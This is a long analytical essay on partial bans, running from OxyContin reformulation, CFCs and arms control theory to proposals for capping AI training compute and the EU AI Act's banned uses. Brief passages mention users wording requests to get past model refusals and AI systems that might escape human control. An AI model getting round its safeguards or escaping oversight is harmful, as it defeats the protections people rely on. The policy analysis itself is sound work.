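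Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used a statistical test that finds when a trend changes, so they did not have to assume a change in 2010. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, the month the old pill was withdrawn from distribution, and heroin deaths began climbing in September. Heroin deaths grew more where people had already had more access to heroin and opioids. They concluded that each opioid death the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death, which makes r equal to 1.

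Alpert and colleagues also found no net fall in overdose deaths, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. They found some signs of a rise in deaths from fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid. Later work that followed the same states for longer linked the change to further growth in the illegal market, and to more overdose deaths overall in the states where OxyContin misuse had been common.

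### How much of the heroin epidemic did it cause?

Heroin deaths rose by 101% between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues calculated that they would have risen by only 21% without the new OxyContin pill, and so attributed as much as 80% of the increase to it. To get this figure, they had to estimate what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state exists, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

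A 2016 review by Compton and colleagues disputed that the new pill, or any other policy on prescription opioids, was the main cause, because heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that deaths had edged upwards from 2007, but reply that this doesn't explain why deaths suddenly rose so much faster after 2010, or why the change was greatest in states where OxyContin misuse had been common. Heroin may well have been spreading already, in which case the new pill drove many people to it at an especially dangerous time.

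Relatively few people had to switch for this to happen. In a survey of 153 OxyContin users, a third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of that third, or about 23% of the whole group, had moved to heroin. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but it shows how a minority can cancel out a policy's benefits. If 23% of the people who gave up a drug moved to one a little over four times as deadly, the number of deaths would stay the same.

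The most hopeful argument for the new pill is that it could protect people who had not yet started misusing opioids. A teenager in 2012 could not become addicted by crushing a pill that didn't crush. Alpert and colleagues thought such benefits might appear later, and that countries whose opioid problems were just beginning might gain more. The longer-run American evidence is discouraging, because by the time a new generation might have benefited, the illegal market had grown and fentanyl had reached it. That evidence is less relevant to a country where few people are addicted when the pill is changed.

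### Why ozone recovered and overdoses did not

Each restriction sharply reduced the thing it was aimed at, at least for a time. They differed in what took its place.

| Restriction | Main replacement | Who supplied it | Share of the danger that returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Gases that do little or no harm to ozone | Mostly lawful chemical companies | A small fraction for ozone, more for warming |
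| Methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | The same drug, made from other supplies | Illegal producers | Nearly all within 18 months |
| OxyContin, 2010 | Heroin, and later fentanyl | Illegal dealers | All of it, and possibly more |

People who buy refrigerators want cold food and don't care which gas is inside, so engineers could look for a gas that did the same job without the harm. But people addicted to OxyContin wanted the effect of an opioid, and because that effect is closely tied to the danger, the drugs most likely to satisfy the same craving were also likely to kill.

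The replacements for CFCs also came from lawful companies, which mattered because these companies had known addresses, customers and reputations. Governments could therefore tell them what to make next and measure the shift to HFCs. By contrast, people who switched from OxyContin to heroin left a market where a regulator controlled the strength of every pill for one where nobody controlled the strength of the drug. Makers of drug analogues similarly responded to lists of banned substances by selling products whose risks were unknown.

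Revising the rules helped only when the new rules could still affect the people causing the new problem. Members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten the limits on CFCs, bring forward the end of HCFCs and then add limits on HFCs. American lawmakers and officials repeatedly revised their controls on methamphetamine ingredients between 1989 and 2006, but by the end much of the production was in Mexico. Mexico's own measures then had some effect. After Mexico closed a company in 2007 that had been diverting ingredients, admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 56% there and by 48% in Texas, according to the studies that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed. Bringing back the old OxyContin pill would not have made people who were already using heroin switch back.

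Doctors could prescribe methadone or buprenorphine as a safer substitute for OxyContin. These opioids relieve craving and withdrawal at a steady dose, and people who take them are much less likely to die of an overdose. France made buprenorphine widely available through family doctors in the mid-1990s, and its heroin overdose deaths fell by more than three-quarters in about four years, though other changes may have contributed. In 2010, most Americans with an opioid addiction were not receiving this kind of treatment. The Montreal Protocol had a fund that paid factories to switch to something safer, but there was no comparable effort to move OxyContin users into treatment when the old pill was withdrawn. Evans and colleagues noted that five states had since passed laws requiring insurers to cover pills that are harder to abuse, but these laws don't help people who have already switched to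 heroin.

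## Why do some partial bans hold and others fail?

A ban can reduce a danger only if governments agree to it and keep to it. Political scientists have studied when governments do so, mostly for weapons. Some stress how hard it is to check that a rival is complying, and others how much governments want the weapon.

### Telling weapons from civilian goods

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use. Dual use alone therefore can't explain why some agreements fail. Vaynman and Volpe propose two properties that vary from one technology to another.

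*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell the forbidden activity from the permitted one, which for Vaynman and Volpe means telling military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people make it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert a civilian version. A battleship has large guns and heavy armour that a cargo ship lacks. But a plant that enriches uranium for power stations uses the same equipment as one that enriches it for bombs, so other countries need good intelligence or intrusive inspections to catch cheating.

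*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more integrated it is, the more inspectors can learn about things they didn't come to check. Inspectors at a drone factory may learn about many other military and commercial products, while those at a nuclear plant learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

| Military use | Integration | Prospects for an agreement | Example |
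|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Low | Best, with little extra checking needed | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Hard to distinguish | Low | Modest, with intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities | Nuclear technology |
| Easy to distinguish | High | Modest, if countries rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors see | Warships |
| Hard to distinguish | High | Worst (the "dead zone") | Cyber weapons |

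Vaynman and Volpe tested these predictions on 24 technologies, some of which they divided into periods, making 29 episodes. The ratings in *Dual Use Deception* show strong support for the theory in 23 episodes, moderate support in one, neutral results in five and evidence against it in none. But Vaynman and Volpe rated the episodes themselves, and a prediction of "modest" prospects is hard to get wrong. For example, they count both the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a failed attempt in 1964 to freeze missile numbers as strong support for the same prediction.

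Technologies whose civilian and military uses became harder to tell apart provide better evidence. In 1967, when satellites were few and specialised, governments banned weapons of mass destruction in orbit without inspections, because American officials were confident they could identify Soviet weapons there. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned weapons, and the Americans refused. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Poor relations can't be the whole explanation, since the two governments signed an agreement on missiles in 1979.

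### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that agreements are rare because inspectors would learn about more than compliance. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain the rarity, since a country could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. An agreement needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side could use what it learns to attack or to win an arms race.

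A small example with invented numbers shows how this can rule out a deal. East has promised West not to build a certain weapon. East would gain 30 by cheating undetected and lose 20 if West caught it. If p is the chance of detection, East's expected gain from cheating is:

30(1 − p) − 20p = 30 − 50p

Cheating therefore stops paying when p reaches 0.6. West's satellites and spies achieve only 0.2 on their own, so inspectors have to add 0.4.

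Keeping the deal is worth 12 to West, and attacking without the inspectors' information would gain it nothing. But if each 0.1 the inspectors add to p also makes an attack worth 4 more, then attacking is worth as much as the deal once they have raised p by 0.3, to 0.5. East can't safely let p go any higher. West needs p to be at least 0.6, so they cannot make a deal, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

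If the inspectors used equipment that revealed half as much, East could accept a p of up to 0.8, so any p between 0.6 and 0.8 would work. If West's satellites could instead reach 0.6 alone, West would need no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon was.

Inspections that verify a ban can also expose a government's weaknesses, which gives it a reason to resist them. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war materials were. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office that guarded him, while the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him.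 He had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but he could not prove it without making himself more vulnerable to those plots.

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around the problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles. American negotiators had first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but their own government decided it could not accept such inspections at home. They later proposed a sensor at a single missile factory that would identify banned missiles without revealing the designs of the others.

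The attempted missile freeze of 1964 failed, while talks in the early 1970s succeeded. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. In another paper, Vaynman and Volpe say the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise, because the Soviet Union had moved them into silos that looked nothing like its civilian launch sites. Both changes were probably needed, since monitoring the missiles meant photographing the silos and telling them apart from civilian launch sites.

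### Value, horror and clear lines

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that whether a limit holds depends on whether governments want it and how easy it is to keep. Governments weigh a weapon's "perceived horribleness", including the suffering it causes and its tendency to kill civilians or destabilise a crisis, against its military value, which matters most. A limit is easier to keep if it is clear, armies can obey it in practice, each side can see what the other is doing and few countries have to cooperate. In wartime, they argue, fear of retaliation restrains armies more than law does.

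Some researchers don't think military value alone determines whether a ban holds. Even the threat of poison gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and aim. If only usefulness mattered, far more armies would use gas.

One historical survey of limits on weapons has 44 entries, from ancient Indian rules on poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which are bombs or shells that scatter smaller ones.

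| Result, as Scharre and Lamberth judged it | Entries |
|---|---|
| Successful | 16 |
| Generally or largely successful | 9 |
| Mixed, or some success | 3 |
| Overtaken by technology but followed in spirit | 1 |
| Collapsed after the Cold War | 3 |
| Short-lived | 3 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Unknown | 3 |

Of the 41 limits with known results, 25 (61%) were at least generally successful. A new ban doesn't necessarily have the same chance of working, because the count gives the ban on weapons on the Moon as much weight as the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, though no government had much reason to arm the Moon. The count also includes five rounds of American and Soviet or Russian nuclear limits, ending with New START, as a single "successful" entry. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency measures in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future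 of Nuclear Arms Control*, and the treaty expired in 2026.

### Simple bans and graded ones

Scharre and Lamberth write that "simplicity is key" to whether a ban holds. They draw on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an obvious place for rivals to stop. "No gas" is a focal point because both sides know at once when somebody has used gas. A rule that permits some uses or amounts and forbids others leaves more to argue about. Between the world wars, governments agreed that submarines could attack merchant ships only under certain conditions. Commanders found the conditions impractical, and restraint collapsed once war came.

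The survey gives this argument some support. None of the three rules on how armies may use a weapon clearly succeeded, and only one of the four limits on quantity or deployment did. Of the 13 outright bans on use whose results are known, eight were at least generally successful. But governments may agree to outright bans mainly on weapons they can do without. If so, the weapons' low value would explain both why the rules were simple and why they succeeded.

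The main objection to simple bans is that governments rarely agree to them when the technology is useful. Coe and Vaynman observe that the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have made armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would not have had to tell army lorries from farmers' lorries, but everyone would have lost the use of them. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel land mines, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they fear a Russian attack.

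Some bans that look complete have exceptions in their definitions. The cluster munitions treaty forbids its members to use the weapons under any circumstances, but its definition leaves out weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions, as long as each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, aims at a single target and can disable itself. Australia made sure the definition let it keep one of its artillery shells. Scharre and Lamberth think the drafters put the exceptions in the definition because an absolute rule carries more stigma.

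Graded limits can also be easier to monitor than total bans, which the argument for simplicity overlooks. Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a country to 100 nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to none. Five hidden bombs would hardly matter to a rival that had 100 of its own, but they could be decisive against one that had given up all of them. Joy's proposed ceiling of 100 weapons worldwide would therefore be easier to police than abolition, even though abolition is the simpler rule.

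### Whether governments want a deal

Monitoring matters only if both sides are willing to make a deal, and Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that nuclear rivals currently are not. Even willing governments may want different things. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes agreements meant to disarm, to make war less likely and to gain an advantage, and finds that governments often pursue all three aims at once. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government seeking superiority should prefer to spend less to get it, so seeking superiority doesn't by itself rule out a deal.

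The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that hostile governments will not limit weapons they consider critical and that the United States avoids acting on violations in order to protect negotiations. The second claim is a serious objection to Coe and Vaynman's argument. In the example above, if East lost nothing when West caught it, its expected gain from cheating would be 30(1 − p), so only certain detection would deter it and better inspectors would do little good.

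Vaynman's newer work puts more weight on domestic politics. According to the New Books Network, her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements possible. This could explain why the same weapon is negotiable in one decade and not in another. The INF talks seem to fit, since they succeeded after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. By then, Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

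### Germs and gas

The chemical treaty has inspectors, while the biological treaty has none and failed to stop the Soviet programme. The chemical treaty is unusual in requiring verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only one other major non-nuclear agreement since 1945 that did so, and governments have abandoned it.

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* gives modern biological and chemical weapons identical scores, rating both as hard to distinguish from civilian technology, little used by armed forces and closely related to large civilian industries. Yet it places biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons in the group where inspection is workable, and the scores don't explain the difference. A finer scale might, because a chemical arsenal weighs many tonnes, whereas a small sample of germs can grow into a large one.

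Coe and Vaynman can explain why the United States refused biological inspections in 2001, since it did so partly to protect secrets. But they would not have expected a ban in 1972 that nobody could check. The weapons' low military value better explains why the Americans, at least, accepted that ban. Scharre and Lamberth rate both treaties "generally successful, with some exceptions", which hides the largest difference between them. The treaties are also harder to compare because governments signed the chemical one after the Cold War had ended.

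### Lasers and warheads

The ban on blinding lasers has held, but START II's limit of one warhead on each land-based missile never took effect. Vaynman and Volpe would have given the missile limit the better prospects. They put missiles in the category most favourable to agreements, and lasers, which have many civilian and military uses, in one with modest prospects. They claim only that technology makes agreements easier or harder when other things are equal, and problems with monitoring did not stop START II. That is a fair defence, but it means their theory leaves out what decided START II's fate.

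Their measure compares military lasers with civilian ones, so it also misses the distinction that the laser ban makes, between lasers designed to blind and other military lasers. An inspector could not always tell those two kinds apart, yet the ban held. This suggests that a ban can hold despite being hard to inspect if few armies want to break it.

Scharre and Lamberth's emphasis on military value best fits the blinding laser ban and START II. Armies gave up little by forgoing blinding lasers, while Russia would have lost its most powerful missiles under START II. Their other conditions fit less well, because START II failed even though its rule of one warhead per missile was clear and only two countries had to agree. Maurer's point about advantage helps explain that failure, because the United States would have given up much less than Russia.

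### Ozone and encryption

The Montreal Protocol nearly ended the production of CFCs, while the United States largely abandoned its limits on exporting encryption in 2000. Vaynman and Volpe leave encryption out of their data because it is not a weapon. CFCs aren't weapons either, so comparing the two cases is a way to test whether the explanations apply beyond weapons.

Encryption would clearly belong in the dead zone, because nearly every business uses it and the same software protects both shops and spies. CFCs were also widely used, but the treaty restricted them for almost every purpose, so inspectors seldom had to work out why a buyer wanted them. Scientists could also detect illegal production by sampling the air, without revealing other secrets. Coe and Vaynman would expect an agreement to be easiest under these conditions.

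CFCs were very useful, but most buyers could replace them. Scharre and Lamberth count uniqueness as part of a weapon's value, and by that reasoning CFCs became much less valuable once substitutes were available. Their near-total ban therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that governments won't completely give up a valuable technology. Buyers who needed secrecy had no substitute for strong encryption, but they could get it from foreign companies that the American rule didn't bind.

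The 40-bit limit on encryption was also clear, but it still failed. Scharre and Lamberth advise governments to base rules for a new technology on what a weapon is intended to do, because technical details change. An encryption rule written this way would not have become outdated as computers got faster. But officials would have had to find out why each customer wanted encryption, which is much harder than checking the length of a key.

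## What has been concluded from these cases about AI?

People who want limits on AI often cite the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as evidence that governments can control a dangerous technology. Critics reply that AI differs too much from these weapons for the comparison to be useful.

### A backup strategy

Maas collected his cases of abandoned technologies partly to answer the claim that competition between states and companies makes holding back on AI impossible. In his essay for Verfassungsblog, he calls this claim too pessimistic because governments and companies have shown more restraint than their interests would suggest.

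But Maas doesn't conclude that restraint over AI is likely. The technologies that countries gave up on their own often took a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing during development. In some cases a single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. These conditions are weaker or absent for AI, since a company can sell each model while it develops the next one. He adds that AI also lacks many of the features that helped countries agree on joint bans. He therefore recommends restraint only as a backup strategy, which he thinks lawyers should study.

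He also wants them to look beyond treaties. Early work on neural networks, the approach behind today's AI, may have been delayed by decades because money and hardware went to a rival approach. Governments might slow a line of research by steering hardware investment elsewhere. But the earlier delay was an accident, and repeating it on purpose would be much harder now that companies have built so many data centres for neural networks.

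### What people take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. These works draw on different episodes. Katja Grace studied Leo Szilard, a physicist who tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built a bomb, and found that he had at most limited success. The philosopher Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until the last moment, because their key ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind.

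In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. Zaidi and Dafoe see the plan as evidence that a shock can briefly make drastic proposals respectable. Boudreaux and colleagues attribute its failure to the Soviet Union's belief that it would preserve American dominance, and they expect rivals to reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

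Other proposals adapt later nuclear ideas. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, proposes sharing the benefits of AI widely while restricting supplies to countries that stay outside the arrangement. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues start from mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed. They suggest that the threat of sabotage could similarly deter a country from trying to dominate the world with AI.

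Critics of these comparisons argue that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon has only one purpose. They also point out that software is easy to copy and hard to detect, that private companies do most AI development, and that the technology may change faster than an international agency can respond. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima had shown what a nuclear bomb would do. Much of this criticism targets proposals for an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites.

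Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if the technologies are not very similar. Researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence and learn which approaches failed, and the comparison makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Differences between the technologies can also be instructive. Inspectors can't weigh software as they weigh uranium, so several researchers have turned to computer chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count.

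This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't support any particular treaty. Someone who learns from the IAEA that inspectors can monitor a factory still has to show that monitoring data centres would prevent dangerous AI. Hatz also selected works that already used nuclear history to give advice about AI, so her sample contains many people who find the comparison helpful.

### Inspecting chips as if they were uranium

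The most detailed proposals would limit the computing used to train AI models, which developers measure by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models, so this number roughly indicates what a model might be able to do.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty on this basis in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The paper defines *superintelligence* as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task.

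| Operations in a training run | What the draft treaty would require |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Nothing |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance notice, approved methods only, and permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | A ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³, if the run adds to a model that already existed | A ban |

The treaty would also require owners to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to keep it where inspectors could monitor it. Many of its provisions have precedents. The IAEA already uses cameras and seals at nuclear sites, and the INF Treaty let inspectors monitor the exits of missile factories. A 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and a 1922 naval treaty set limits so low that the great powers had to scrap ships.

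Scher and colleagues write that a precedent shows governments can put such a measure into effect, but doesn't show that the measure will achieve its aim. They also point out where a precedent is too weak for their purpose. The ban on blinding lasers, for example, covers use and transfer, while they want to stop anyone from creating superintelligence, even by accident.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar "Compute Pause Button". It compares chips to the ingredients of chemical weapons, which also have many lawful uses. Manufacturers would give each powerful chip a digital identity, an international registry would record its owner and location, and some chips might switch themselves off if somebody used more computing than permitted.

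Both proposals for AI are more optimistic about their model, the chemical weapons treaty, than its record justifies. Both say the treaty's inspections make it difficult for a state to keep a weapons programme secret. But Syria either hid some of its sarin from inspectors or made more, and Russia has been accused of running an undeclared programme. Both proposals would also copy the treaty's surprise inspections. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, and inspections that governments are reluctant to request may deter very little.

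Chips are harder to track than nuclear material because they give off no radiation and factories make millions of them every year. Anyone who obtains the file of a trained model can also copy it, which is impossible with uranium. But one Taiwanese company makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, so inspectors would have few factories to watch.

Finding the chips that already exist would be harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their limit of 16 is well inside the range where they expect cheating to be hard to detect.

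### How quickly a training limit goes out of date

A limit of 16 chips makes sense alongside the limits on training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could complete 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Under the American rule of November 2026, a Chinese company can rent about 750 chips in one data centre, enough to reach 10²⁴ in about 16 days.

However, training limits suffer from threshold drift just as export limits do. Better methods have been reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, the requirement falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. In one week, 16 chips could then train a model as capable as one that takes them two years to train today. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current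 language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven on its own.

Regulators could keep lowering the computing limit, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips as well. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts revise the limit regularly, lowering it if a model matched the best existing ones on a broad set of tests while using less computing.

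The thresholds already in law are much milder than a cap. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can change that number without going back to the full parliament. A company that crosses the threshold can still train and sell its model. The law therefore provides little evidence about whether a cap would hold, because companies have much less reason to evade a reporting duty than a ban.

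### Europe's banned uses

The AI Act also bans some uses of AI outright, whatever the size of the model. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act* lists three of the banned practices: harmful manipulation, social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment) and the live identification of people at a distance, for example by their faces.

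Some banned uses of AI differ only slightly from permitted ones. The Act forbids using AI to predict that a particular person will commit a crime if the prediction is based only on a profile of that person. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part I* explains that the ban doesn't cover predictions about places or companies, or systems that help a human assess objective facts directly linked to a crime. The police may therefore use AI to predict where burglaries will happen, and much the same software could be lawful or unlawful depending on what they use it to predict.

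Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and the other covers those that make child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording, which forbids selling such a system, putting it into service or using it. The bans followed an international outcry after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced sexualised images of real people, including Sweden's deputy prime minister.

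The bans cover more than apps built to undress people in photographs. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that developers may not sell an AI system in the EU unless it has adequate safeguards against producing this material. A general image generator can therefore stay on the market only with such safeguards, though it may still produce legal nudity. For images of adults, legality depends on whether the person agreed to the picture, which software can't tell from the picture itself. Many developers will probably refuse all such requests involving real people, which would block somewhat more than the law forbids.

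Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, said he wanted to tackle the technology itself instead of reprimanding the platforms that spread the images, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In practice, the authorities also need the platforms' help. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep apps that make such images off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover.

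It is too early to know whether the bans have reduced the harm. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban began. This is best read as a baseline for later comparisons. Enforcement is more worrying. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed regulators 15 months after the deadline, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission is also still taking comments on its guidelines for the new bans, until 8 January 2027.

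Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the law to make such images harder to produce and to make large companies think more about safeguards. Large companies have European offices and revenue to lose, but a small site run from another continent may have neither, and its users may hardly notice the ban. The most useful measure would be whether fewer people find fake images of themselves, because a count of blocked sites would miss users who had moved to new ones.

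### Banning a level of ability

In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures. As Scher and colleagues report, the ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported the work. The signatories didn't ask anyone to give up chatbots, medical AI or self-driving cars. On paper this is a clear case of partial relinquishment, since the ban would cover one level of ability and still allow everything below it.

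The statement is not binding, and a government that wanted to enforce it would first have to decide how to recognise superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define it in their treaty as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but, as with mirror bacteria, nobody could safely test for that ability.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they say nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their treaty therefore limits computing, and under it, anyone who carries out an unauthorised training run above the limit is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

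This makes the ban much broader. The limit of 10²⁴ operations is below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3, an ordinary chatbot by the standards of 2025. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit. People could keep using those models, but companies could not train new general-purpose ones of the same size. Trying to enforce a statement that would forbid only superintelligence thus leads to a treaty that stops most progress in general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues defend the margin by arguing that nobody knows where the danger begins.

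### What companies held back in 2026

Some AI companies have restricted part of their own work. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its safety rules. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen some safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

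Like an export control, OpenAI's restriction limits who can use the dangerous ability. The model still has the ability and testers can use it, so the protection depends on choosing the right testers, preventing theft of the model and stopping everyone else from getting past the refusals.

AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in a simulated environment and is rewarded for success. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, while most of its training resumed. This pause resembles the biologists' pause of 1974, which the whole field observed, but it applied only to Anthropic.

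There seem to be no public figures on how many attacks or accidents either measure prevented. Even complete success at one company could have a limited effect if a rival soon offered the same abilities without the restrictions. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Six months is long enough to repair some of the software a new model could attack, which may be the best argument for a restriction everyone expects to be temporary.

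### Can dangerous abilities be separated from useful ones?

Kaczynski's objection comes up again with all these limits, because an AI system's dangerous abilities may come from the same training as its useful ones.

Separation looks most feasible for specialised systems. A program that reads medical scans can't plan a cyberattack, and even Scher and colleagues would encourage work on systems like it. Separation can also work for a general system when the harmful output is recognisable. A filter can check an image for naked bodies and real faces, and a developer loses few customers by blocking images that contain both.

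Hacking skills are much harder to separate from the skills needed for defense. Engineers and attackers both have to find a flaw in a program before they can repair or exploit it. A model that can't find flaws would be safer but of little use to defenders, which helps explain why OpenAI restricted who could use the ability instead of trying to delete it. Work in the defensive laboratories that the Biological Weapons Convention permits is hard to separate from weapons work for the same reason.

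Those who doubt that narrow limits can work also argue that engineers can't simply find and remove one of a large model's abilities, because they don't write those abilities line by line. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Scher and colleagues note that users can fairly easily find wording that gets past the refusals. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities can't reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. They conclude that governments should limit computing power, which an inspector can measure before a model exists.

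But limits on inputs are hard to keep narrow too. A cap on computing also needs a ban on some research, because better methods let developers do more with the same computing. Scher and colleagues admit that such a ban is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think it could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Ord's account of the Manhattan Project counts against this, since Soviet spies obtained key ideas even from a wartime programme with strict security. Leaking a better training method also doesn't require smuggling heavy material such as uranium.

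A cap on training also does nothing about dangerous models that already exist. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control how people used it as well as how companies trained new ones. They didn't think existing models were clearly that dangerous. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra suggest that controls on use have since become necessary, at least for hacking.

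The broad approach would also have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up beneficial AI and create surveillance powers that a government could abuse. They answer that without it, perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would threaten freedom far more. This is persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but someone who considers it remote would see the treaty's losses as unnecessary. Arms control precedents cannot settle which of them is right.

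I think limits on use are a reasonable way to deal with fake sexual images, because each image does limited harm and the authorities can learn from early failures. They are a poor way to deal with a system that might escape human control, because people might not be able to recover from the first failure. If that danger is real, a limit has to apply before training is finished, and so far only limits on inputs can do that.

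Further research could change these conclusions. Narrow limits would become much more credible if developers removed a dangerous ability from a general model without reducing its other performance, and outside experts then tried hard to restore that ability and failed. Limits on computing would lose most of their value if small teams began producing highly capable models on a few dozen chips.
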